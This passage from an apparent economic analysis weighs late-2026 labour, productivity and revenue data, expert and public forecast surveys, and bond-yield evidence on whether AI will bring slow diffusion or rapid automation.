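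Revenue figures are more up to date than most surveys. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The company's annualized revenue of $68 billion equals about 0.14 percent of what the world's workers earn. Revenue grows more slowly than use when prices are falling, and it overstates the effect on output if customers are mostly experimenting.

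### Output, productivity and jobs in late 2026

US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That rate would be remarkable if it lasted, but growth over the full year was a more ordinary 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

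Revisions to productivity data can be as large as the effects economists are looking for. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put second-quarter productivity growth at 1.4 percent, but by November the figure was 2.1 percent, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That 0.7-point revision equals the annual gain that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter, and the bureau's release does not separate AI's contribution to growth from other causes.

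The labour market looks healthy by the usual measure, unemployment. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from September and October. The bureau's margin of error for one month's change in payrolls is more than 100,000 jobs, so the reported fall could have been a modest gain.

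Unemployment fell partly because the labour force shrank, by 1 million over the year according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). AI is unlikely to have driven people out of the job market, because displacement should raise both the number of people outside the labour force who want a job and the number who have given up because they believe no jobs are available. In November, the first number fell by 547,000 and the second fell by 120,000, to 328,000. Participation was 61.8 percent and had barely changed since January. One economist quoted by Rainey called the November report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job already has one.

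The same numbers give a rough estimate of output growth. The labour force shrank by 1 million and the number of unemployed people by 0.9 million, so employment barely changed. If hours worked barely changed too, productivity growth of 2.1 percent means that business output grew by about 2 percent, slightly below average GDP growth for 2021 to 2025 and far below the 4 percent ceiling for slow diffusion.

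Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while consumer prices rose by 3.7 percent, so real wages fell by 0.7 percent as productivity rose by 2.1 percent. This could fit a pattern of AI displacing workers. If those figures described all pay and output, labour's share of income would have fallen by about 2.8 percent, or 1.7 percentage points. But consumer prices differ from the prices businesses receive, and wages often lag when inflation rises. AI would become a likely explanation only if the fall continued after inflation settled.

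### Young workers and office jobs

AI can harm a small group of workers without noticeably changing national totals. The best-known evidence of this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), which used monthly payroll records covering millions of American workers. After generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little.

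The study compares jobs within the same firm, so its results can't be due to exposed workers being concentrated at struggling companies, but they could be due to a shock to particular occupations. For example, technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt junior programmers with or without AI. Karger and colleagues note that wages in the exposed roles rose as employment fell, which may mean that firms were employing fewer but more experienced people.

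Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would barely show in national employment data. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs and a fifth of them work in the occupations most exposed to AI, a 13 percent fall in that group's employment would lower total employment by about 0.2 percent (0.08 × 0.2 × 0.13), or around 340,000 jobs.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested the AI explanation more directly in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the records ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment like the American one, but it was not closely linked to whether a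 person's employer had adopted AI.

The Danish data are the best reason to doubt that AI explains the American result. If AI were replacing young workers, the firms that adopted it should have cut back the most. The data still leave some room for an effect, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, or may lose work to a customer who now does it with AI. Danish employers also may not respond as American ones do.

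Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at the Budget Lab at Yale, used household survey data to measure how far the mix of occupations across the whole economy had shifted since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared this with the shift over the same number of months after earlier technologies arrived. The mix had changed only about one percentage point faster than during the early spread of the internet, and part of the shift began before ChatGPT. Their method can detect a broad upheaval but would miss a hiring freeze that affected young people in many occupations at once, and it provides little evidence about causes.

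In a 2026 analysis summarised by Karger and colleagues, Davis finds that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those sectors have not fallen. Falling demand for workers would normally lower both employment and wages. Wages may be slow to adjust, or the fall in junior hiring may have raised average pay by leaving a larger share of senior, better-paid workers.

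The largest recent estimate is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. It comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

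The report lists AI as a possible cause. The timing weakens that explanation, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had changed how they worked. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on extending the old trend, and white-collar hiring just before the pandemic may have been too fast to last. Even so, early automation of cognitive work would create this kind of wide split between office work and everything else. The split is more informative than any change in total employment.

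### Faster tasks and unchanged statistics

Experiments can isolate AI's effect by assigning its use at random. In July 2025, METR published an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and those tasks took them 19 percent longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Studies that ask workers how much time AI saves them could therefore be badly wrong.

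The programmers were using tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training software run faster. METR randomly gave some of them Claude Fable 5 and the rest the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another on a single task with a checkable result, not the total benefit of using AI.

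Gains of this size on a task can become much smaller in national data. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that fill a fifth of the working day, and 30 percent of workers use it for them. The saving is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3 percent of all hours. If this saving builds up over three years and workers turn every saved hour into output, it adds about one percentage point a year to productivity growth. If half the saved time goes to checking the results or working more slowly, it adds about half a point.

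Colleagues can also delay the gain. If a programmer writes code twice as fast, the code may have to wait for a reviewer who reads no faster than before. In other work, AI may help firms take business from one another without raising total output. For example, two rival companies may both have to use it to write better advertisements just to keep their customers.

GDP also leaves out some of the benefit. A family that uses a chatbot to fill in a tax form may save several hours, but no sale takes place, and if they used to pay an accountant, GDP falls. Firms' spending on reorganisation also lowers measured productivity at first, an effect known as the J-curve. For all these reasons, normal productivity growth is compatible with large gains on individual tasks. But the absence of those gains from the aggregate figures doesn't prove that a boom is coming, because AI may also be doing little outside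 the tasks that suit it.

### Why the two scenarios look alike early on

Korinek and colleagues say the muted data could mean either that the effects of AI will stay small or that the United States is at the very start of a much larger change. In their model, almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

The adoption curves used earlier show why. Suppose AI does 2 percent of all work at the end of 2026. Its share takes 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent on a fast curve and 30 years on a slow one.

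| End of year | Share of work done by AI, fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| 2036 | 44% | 8% |

The rapid automation and slow diffusion scenarios would be easy to tell apart by 2036, but at the end of 2028 they differ by only 1.4 percentage points in the share of work that involves AI. If AI saves 30 percent of the time on that work, the difference in output is about 0.4 percent, or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Revisions to a single quarter of productivity data can be three times as large.

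How long a real effect would take to stand out depends on the noise. Suppose quarterly productivity growth, at annual rates, scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Averaging over n quarters reduces that spread to 2.5/√n, if the quarters are independent. For an effect of d points to exceed two standard deviations of the average, n must be at least

(2 × 2.5 / d)²

A lasting gain of 0.7 points would take 51 quarters, or about 13 years, to show up in productivity data. A gain of 2 points would take seven quarters, and one of 4 points would take two. These estimates are optimistic because they assume forecasters know what the trend would have been without AI. Productivity data can therefore reveal a take-off within months of its start, but they give little warning of one. A year of normal figures is only weak evidence for slow diffusion.

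### Indicators that could differ early

Comparisons between groups of workers can detect smaller effects of AI than national totals can. If AI eliminates 10 percent of the jobs in occupations that employ 5 percent of workers, total employment falls by 0.5 percent, or about 800,000 jobs. At the average pace since April 2023, job growth elsewhere would offset that loss in about eight months. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with other occupations also removes much of the effect of the business cycle, because a recession usually cuts jobs in construction and factories as well as in offices.

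Relative pay is one such comparison. The Anthropic scenarios imply that by 2030 cognitive wages will fall relative to other wages by about 1 percent in the modest case, 6 percent in the substantial case and 34 percent in the extreme case. But relative pay can also shift a lot for other reasons. After the pandemic, for example, pay in low-wage jobs rose quickly because employers were short of staff. A relative fall of 1 or 2 percent in cognitive wages would therefore be weak evidence that AI was the cause.

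The scenarios differ just as clearly on cognitive employment. About 100 million Americans work in cognitive occupations, so a 2 percent fall in one year would mean 2 million fewer jobs, roughly ten times the average annual decline in white-collar employment since April 2023.

The table gives a threshold for each indicator, based on a judgement about what would be hard to explain by normal fluctuation. A recession would make most of these thresholds unreliable.

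| Indicator | Latest reading | Change that would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI does with no human help | About 12% of Google's code changes | More than half, and in other kinds of work besides software |
| Office and professional employment | Down 0.7 million since April 2023 | Down 2 million in a year while other jobs grow |
| Pay in exposed jobs relative to other jobs | No fall in pay in exposed sectors | Down 5% in a year |
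| Labour share of income | About 60% | Down 3 points in two years with steady inflation |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.1% over the year | Above 4% on average for two years |
| Labour force participation | 61.8% | Down more than 1 point in two years |

The first three should move earliest. AI has to take over work before it can displace people, and displaced workers usually look for other jobs before they give up, so participation will probably respond last, even though a fall below 55 percent is one of the tests for rapid automation. To reach that level by the end of 2036, participation would have to fall by an average of almost 0.7 points a year, while economists already expect ageing to lower it by a little over 0.1 points a year.

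Revenue and investment in data centres are less useful for distinguishing the scenarios. Both are growing very fast, but investors would also invest heavily in AI if they wrongly expected rapid automation. Longer time horizons are mostly evidence of whether AI can do the work. A model that met Epoch's employee standard across a varied set of office tasks would be more informative, because it would close part of the gap between benchmarks and jobs.

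Evidence of rapid automation would be more convincing if employment and relative pay fell together, within a year or two, in occupations as different as programming, accounting and law, and fell most at the firms that had handed the most work to AI. The Danish study looked for that link between firms' use of AI and early-career employment and found little sign of it. A sharp fall in one occupation would not be enough, because programmers or call centre workers could lose their jobs in large numbers during slow diffusion, as telephone operators did, without much effect on total employment.

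## What economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters expect

Current data fit both slow diffusion and rapid automation, so the probabilities assigned to them depend partly on judgement. The most complete record of informed judgement is the survey that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. They asked respondents separately how capable AI will become and how a given level of capability would affect the economy.

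### Who answered, and what they were asked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The people who completed it and met the entry criteria were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of those in the survey came from the top 2 percent of a US government forecasting tournament. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

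Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished. The economists among them were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous people that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for this. People willing to spend eight hours forecasting AI may still differ from their colleagues in ways that the weighting doesn't correct.

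Each respondent gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
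- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and cuts years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. In their economic forecasts, respondents had to consider separately whether anyone would use it.

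On average, economists assigned a 38.6 percent probability to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, with 45.0 percent on slow and 12.6 percent on rapid. AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62 percent, almost the same as economists. Forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of economists put slow progress below 17 percent, and another quarter put it at 60 percent or more.

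The software part of the slow scenario has probably already happened. The best public models complete half of the METR tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so they should complete well over half of those that take a day. The 38.6 percent probability given to slow progress looks too high by December 2026, even though freelance jobs are less clearly defined than METR's tasks and the scenario also covers robots.

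### Forecasts of growth and participation

The table gives the median forecasts with and without the assumption of rapid progress. For growth, the last column gives the range of most other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, and for participation, it gives the Congressional Budget Office's projections.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Other projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
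| GDP growth a year, 2025 to 2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.9 to 2.1% |
| With rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | – |
| GDP growth a year, 2045 to 2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.3 to 1.6% |
| With rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | – |
| Participation, 2030 | 61% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| With rapid AI progress | 59% | 60% | 59% | – |
| Participation, 2050 | 58% | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| With rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% | 55% | – |

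Economists expect growth only about half a percentage point higher than most official forecasters do. The exception is the White House budget office, which expects 2.8 percent growth for 2025 to 2029.

It may seem odd that economists give 61 percent to moderate or rapid progress and still forecast ordinary growth. Their answers are consistent, though. Their median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid, and weighting these by the average probabilities gives

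0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent.

If they had expected growth of 15 percent in the rapid scenario, the same probabilities would have produced an overall forecast of 4.1 percent. Their overall forecast is low because they think even very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth.

They expect a larger effect on work. They forecast that labor force participation will fall from 62 percent in February 2026 to 55 percent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and to 59.2 percent if it progresses slowly. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. Among today's 270 million American adults, that would be about 11 million people.

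How much of the fall in labour force participation to 55 percent would be due to AI depends on what would have happened without it. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation to average 62.1 percent in the late 2040s, about three percentage points higher than economists expect even with slow AI progress. If the budget office is right about ageing and immigration, AI would account for nearly all of the fall.

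The survey's forecasts also differ from the Anthropic scenarios, in which AI displaces office and professional workers. Even with rapid AI progress, economists in the survey expect white-collar jobs to stay at around 20 or 21 percent of the labour force, and blue-collar jobs to fall from 13 to 8 percent by 2050. Superforecasters expect the white-collar share to shrink to 16 percent, and AI experts expect it to shrink to 18 percent. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between economists' forecasts for individual occupations and a standard measure of exposure to language models. Economists either expect robots to matter more than chatbots, or did not think much about which tasks current AI does best.

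### Why so little growth from such capable AI

Timing partly explains the 3.3 percent forecast. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so a forecast for 2025 to 2029 covers years before the most capable systems arrive. But timing can't explain the 3.5 percent forecast for 2045 to 2049, some 15 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks.

In written answers summarised by Karger and colleagues, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, giving electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Many also expected shortages of chips, power and data centres, or thought that ageing, lower immigration and trade wars would offset some of AI's contribution to growth. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

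Adoption lags are a good reason to expect little economic effect from AI by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little by the late 2040s. If AI took the average of 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use, most of the transition could be over by then. A forecast of 3.5 percent therefore requires either unusually slow adoption or strong bottlenecks.

People leaving the workforce would also hold down output. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, 1.5 percentage points more than in their overall forecast. They expect GDP growth to be only 1.0 point higher, so the smaller workforce seems to cancel about a third of the productivity gain.

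The earlier bottleneck formula shows roughly how weak an effect economists expect. Growth of 3.5 percent, rather than the 2.0 percent they forecast with slow progress, would leave output about 35 percent higher after 20 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives that increase if AI makes 60 percent of tasks 1.7 times as productive, or 30 percent of tasks 3.5 times as productive. Either gain would be modest for systems that can do years of research in days.

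Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation: respondents may have relied too much on historical data. The survey displayed past figures prominently beside each question, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. All four groups' median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are between 2.4 and 2.5 percent, close to the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years. Such close agreement is suspicious among groups with different backgrounds, although recent growth is also a sensible guide to a period that had already begun.

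Economists' forecasts of AI use also look too low. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030, or 24.2 percent if AI progresses rapidly. The American survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming had already found 5.7 percent in August 2025. If the odds of use kept growing by almost 60 percent a year, the share would pass 10 percent around the end of 2026 and reach about 32 percent by the start of 2030. That growth rate comes from only two readings nine months apart, but faster adoption would matter because slow adoption is the economists' main reason for expecting modest economic growth.

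Some of economists' caution may come from their profession's culture. In an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Ben Casselman, the chief economics correspondent of the New York Times, described their usual attitude to AI as "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness", although the article's headline refers to that dismissal in the past tense.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

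After collecting published forecasts, Tom Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The assumptions he lists support this. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming it can handle tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale and excluding outdoor and physical work. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a scenario in which machines can do everything within 20 years. Economists who accept the same theory could produce both numbers by making different assumptions about what AI can do.

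Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance of their respondents' forecasts. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is useful here because it can be divided into parts that add up to the total.

They began with the bell curves fitted to each person's three percentiles for growth, one for the overall forecast and one for the forecast assuming rapid progress. From these two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating those two as a single scenario. They then pooled everyone's curves and split the variance:

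total variance = average variance within the scenarios + p(1 − p) × D²

Here p is the pooled probability of rapid progress, and D is the difference in average growth between the two scenarios. The last step divided each part into individual forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

The worked example has two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent otherwise. The pooled probability is 25 percent. Four-fifths of it comes from A, so average growth with rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. Average growth with slow or moderate progress, calculated the same way, is 2.24 percent. The difference between these averages, D, is 5.36 points. The variance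 between scenarios is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.4, which is 89 percent of the total, so most of the uncertainty about growth in this example comes from uncertainty about AI progress.

The real economists' answers look completely different. The table shows the shares of variance for growth in 2025 to 2029.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
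| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the odds of rapid progress | 0.3% |

Allowing for rounding, the first two rows add up to the 94.9 percent of variance within scenarios, and the other two add up to the 5.1 percent between scenarios. Disagreement about economic effects contributes about 50 times as much as disagreement about capabilities. Both contribute less than uncertainty, much of which is unrelated to AI. For example, a possible recession makes average growth over five years uncertain.

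Economists disagree about how likely rapid progress in AI capabilities is. A quarter of them put the probability below 7 percent, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. This disagreement adds little to the total because the calculation multiplies it by D², where D is the growth they expect rapid progress to add, and the published shares imply that D is only about 1 point. If D were 7 points, the same spread of probabilities would contribute about as much as their disagreement about economics does now.

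Cunningham and Karger and colleagues may therefore both be right about the people they studied. Cunningham's collection includes models in which very capable AI adds 18 or 30 percentage points to growth, and the people who built them expect growth to depend almost entirely on whether such AI arrives. Most of the economists in the survey expect a small effect whether or not it arrives. The two groups disagree mainly about economics, since they expect very different growth from AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

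Karger and colleagues caution that respondents may have imagined different systems under the same label, because each scenario combines abilities such as research, coding and robotics, and the categories are broad. For example, one person may imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress, while another imagines something far beyond it. Their disagreement about AI would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

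The problem is more serious for 2050 because the scenarios don't cover AI after 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 can have very different expectations for AI in 2040, and the method treats that difference entirely as disagreement about economics. The share of variance attributed to disagreement about economics rises from 11.6 percent for participation in 2030 to 39.7 percent in 2050, and some of the increase probably reflects different views of later AI.

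### Do the forecasts have two peaks?

The pooled forecast of growth for 2025 to 2029 has one peak because the average forecasts for slow or moderate progress and for rapid progress are only about 1 point apart. Their standard deviations are 1.36 and 1.98 points. With these spreads and a 14 percent weight on rapid progress, the averages would have to be about 4.9 points apart to produce a second peak. The pooled forecast of participation in 2050 also has one peak, with averages about 3.7 points apart and standard deviations of 6.4 and 8.2 points.

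Rapid AI progress mostly widens the range of outcomes economists expect. The growth test for rapid automation is average growth above 6 percent. If the fitted curves are roughly normal, economists' answers imply about a 2 percent chance of meeting it in 2025 to 2029 and a 6 or 7 percent chance in 2045 to 2049. Their pooled answers give a higher probability, about 14 percent, to labor force participation below 45 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid.

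The method might miss a small second peak, though. Each person's fitted curve has a single peak, and Karger and colleagues capped extreme values at 10 percent, so forecasts of 15 or 20 percent growth could not form a separate peak.

They also dropped answers that could not be a mixture of the two scenarios. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, and their growth forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points if it happens but only 1 point overall. These answers are inconsistent because rapid progress alone would contribute at least 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the overall variance, which is only 1. The paper describes 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers as incoherent in this way, depending on the question, although its appendix lists 6 to 16 percent.

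Some of those answers may have come from people whose forecasts had two peaks. For example, an economist might see an 8 percent chance of growth around 12 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and otherwise expect about 2.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of that belief is 8.7, but its 90th percentile is only 4.2 percent because the high-growth outcome has less than a 10 percent chance. A bell curve fitted to the three percentiles has a variance of about 1.6, so the method would remove this consistent belief as incoherent. The survey is good evidence that most economists do not expect two sharply different outcomes, but it could easily have missed a minority who do.

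### Later surveys

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI specialists every month, asked its members a shorter version of the same questions. Karger and colleagues compare the results with those of the main survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance on the panel and 10 percent in the main survey. The figures were 23 and 15 percent for AI experts, and 15 and 10 percent for superforecasters. Progress in AI over the winter may have changed people's minds, but the panel has different members, so the differences could also come from who answered.

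The panel's economists still forecast growth of 2.5 percent for 2025 to 2029. If a scenario would add one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points increases expected growth by only 0.1 points, so forecasters can change their minds a lot about AI without visibly changing their growth forecasts.

Computer scientists, whom the main survey did not include as a group, expect larger effects. If progress is rapid, their median growth forecast is 5.0 percent for 2025 to 2029 and 5.5 percent for 2045 to 2049, and a quarter expect 10 percent or more in the later period. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 is 50 percent, and a quarter expect 30 percent or less. They probably know more than economists about what the systems in the scenario could do, but less about what limits economic growth.

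In an August 2026 study from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs to their economic model, then used the model to calculate growth. The median respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight named tasks by 2030. That respondent also expects people to use AI for 40 percent of the work it can do, and expects it to cut the time that work takes by about a third. Workers displaced by AI are expected to take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

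Given the median respondent's answers, the model projects GDP growth of 5.3 percent during 2029. By the start of 2030, GDP is 8.6 percent above its no-AI path, which means growth averages about 3.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median answer was 2.4 percent.

The gap is consistent with people staying close to historical figures when asked about growth itself, but it could also come from the model. Korinek and colleagues convert the eight tasks into a share of all knowledge work, so six tasks become about 70 percent of it. However, the tasks range from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery and are not a representative sample of what people do at work. Only 3,259 respondents answered every question required for the calculation, and those who were unsure may have had different expectations.

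The public also disagrees widely. About 30 percent think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it will at least halve the time. 39 percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent say it never will. The model produces a growth estimate from each respondent's answers, and the middle half of these estimates fall between 3 and 10 percent.

### Published odds of explosive growth

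The economists' survey did not include a question about the probability of growth ten times faster than normal, but a few researchers have published their own estimates. Each estimate depends on a definition, a deadline and an assumption about what AI can do.

In their spring 2023 Asterisk debate, the researchers Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI could do the vast majority of human tasks. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, or roughly 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu also thought it about 80 percent likely that AI would match people's abilities this century, and multiplying his two estimates gives about a 52 percent chance of explosive growth. If Clancy accepted the same 80 percent, his chance would be 8 to 16 percent,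 mostly for growth near the bottom of the explosive range.

Their main disagreement is about the tasks AI can't do. Besiroglu argues that output could rise 10- or 100-fold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, because firms can keep adding digital workers. He argues that explosive growth could be avoided only if people had to do a larger share of tasks or automation took about a century. Clancy replies that the same reasoning applies to earlier machines. Firms could in principle have built unlimited cranes and industrial robots, and the workers those machines replaced moved to other jobs, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent.

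Besiroglu answers that AI is more general than earlier machines, and that developers can improve it simply by buying more computing power. These are good reasons to expect faster automation than in the past, but they don't show that few tasks will remain. Clancy's lower odds depend mainly on how many do.

Later in 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. This is lower than Besiroglu's 65 percent, but he may not have changed his mind, since the joint estimate has a deadline, a second author and a threshold of about 30 percent growth instead of 20.

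According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expects 10 to 15. Erdil's dates are compatible with even odds of such a transformation by 2100. Besiroglu and Clancy gave their odds in a 2023 debate, before any AI system now in use was released, so those odds should not be treated as their views at the end of 2026.

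Combining these conditional odds with economists' views about AI gives much lower probabilities. Suppose rapid progress by 2030 has a 14 percent chance and would meet the debate's condition. Besiroglu's 65 percent then implies about a 9 percent chance that such progress arrives by 2030 and eventually leads to explosive growth, while Clancy's range implies 1.4 to 2.8 percent. Replacing 14 percent with the panel's median of 20 percent raises these figures to 13 percent and 2 to 4 percent.

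## What interest rates, prediction markets and bets imply

The prices investors pay are another record of what people expect, because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if their forecasts are wrong. The price most closely tied to growth is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. The best measure is the yield on bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, which the US Treasury calls TIPS.

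### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push up real interest rates. The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected annual growth of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the return people would want for waiting a year even if they expected to be no richer. The curvature parameter, θ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2.

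If impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent (1 + 1 × 2), and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. If θ is 2, the rates are 5 and 21 percent.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the rule to AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year. With the same impatience and θ of 1, the real rate would be 31 percent. A risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people who may not live to use their savings have less reason to save. In their original post of January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that low 30- to 50-year yields meant either that such AI was unlikely in that period or that investors were badly wrong.

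They used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries to test the link between growth and rates. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one point, real yields tended to rise by about half a point. At that rate, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would add 4 points to yields instead of 8. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in yield changes. The main sample leaves out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so it includes nothing like a jump to 10 percent.

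Chow and colleagues list several exceptions to the rule. If AI brings entirely new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may also save more, which would lower interest rates. The usual correction for this uncertainty subtracts ½ × θ² × the variance of growth from the rate. If θ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 5 points, the rate falls by half a point.

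### Bond yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields at some maturities fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors followed the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should raise yields.

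To test whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time when the window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13 percent, which most economists would not count as significant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the longer windows overlap heavily.

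Sorting the releases by how forecasters reacted makes the pattern clearer. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, for when general AI will arrive moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17. However, Nvidia's share price mostly changed by about as much around both groups as around random dates, which is odd if investors learned a lot about AI from the releases.

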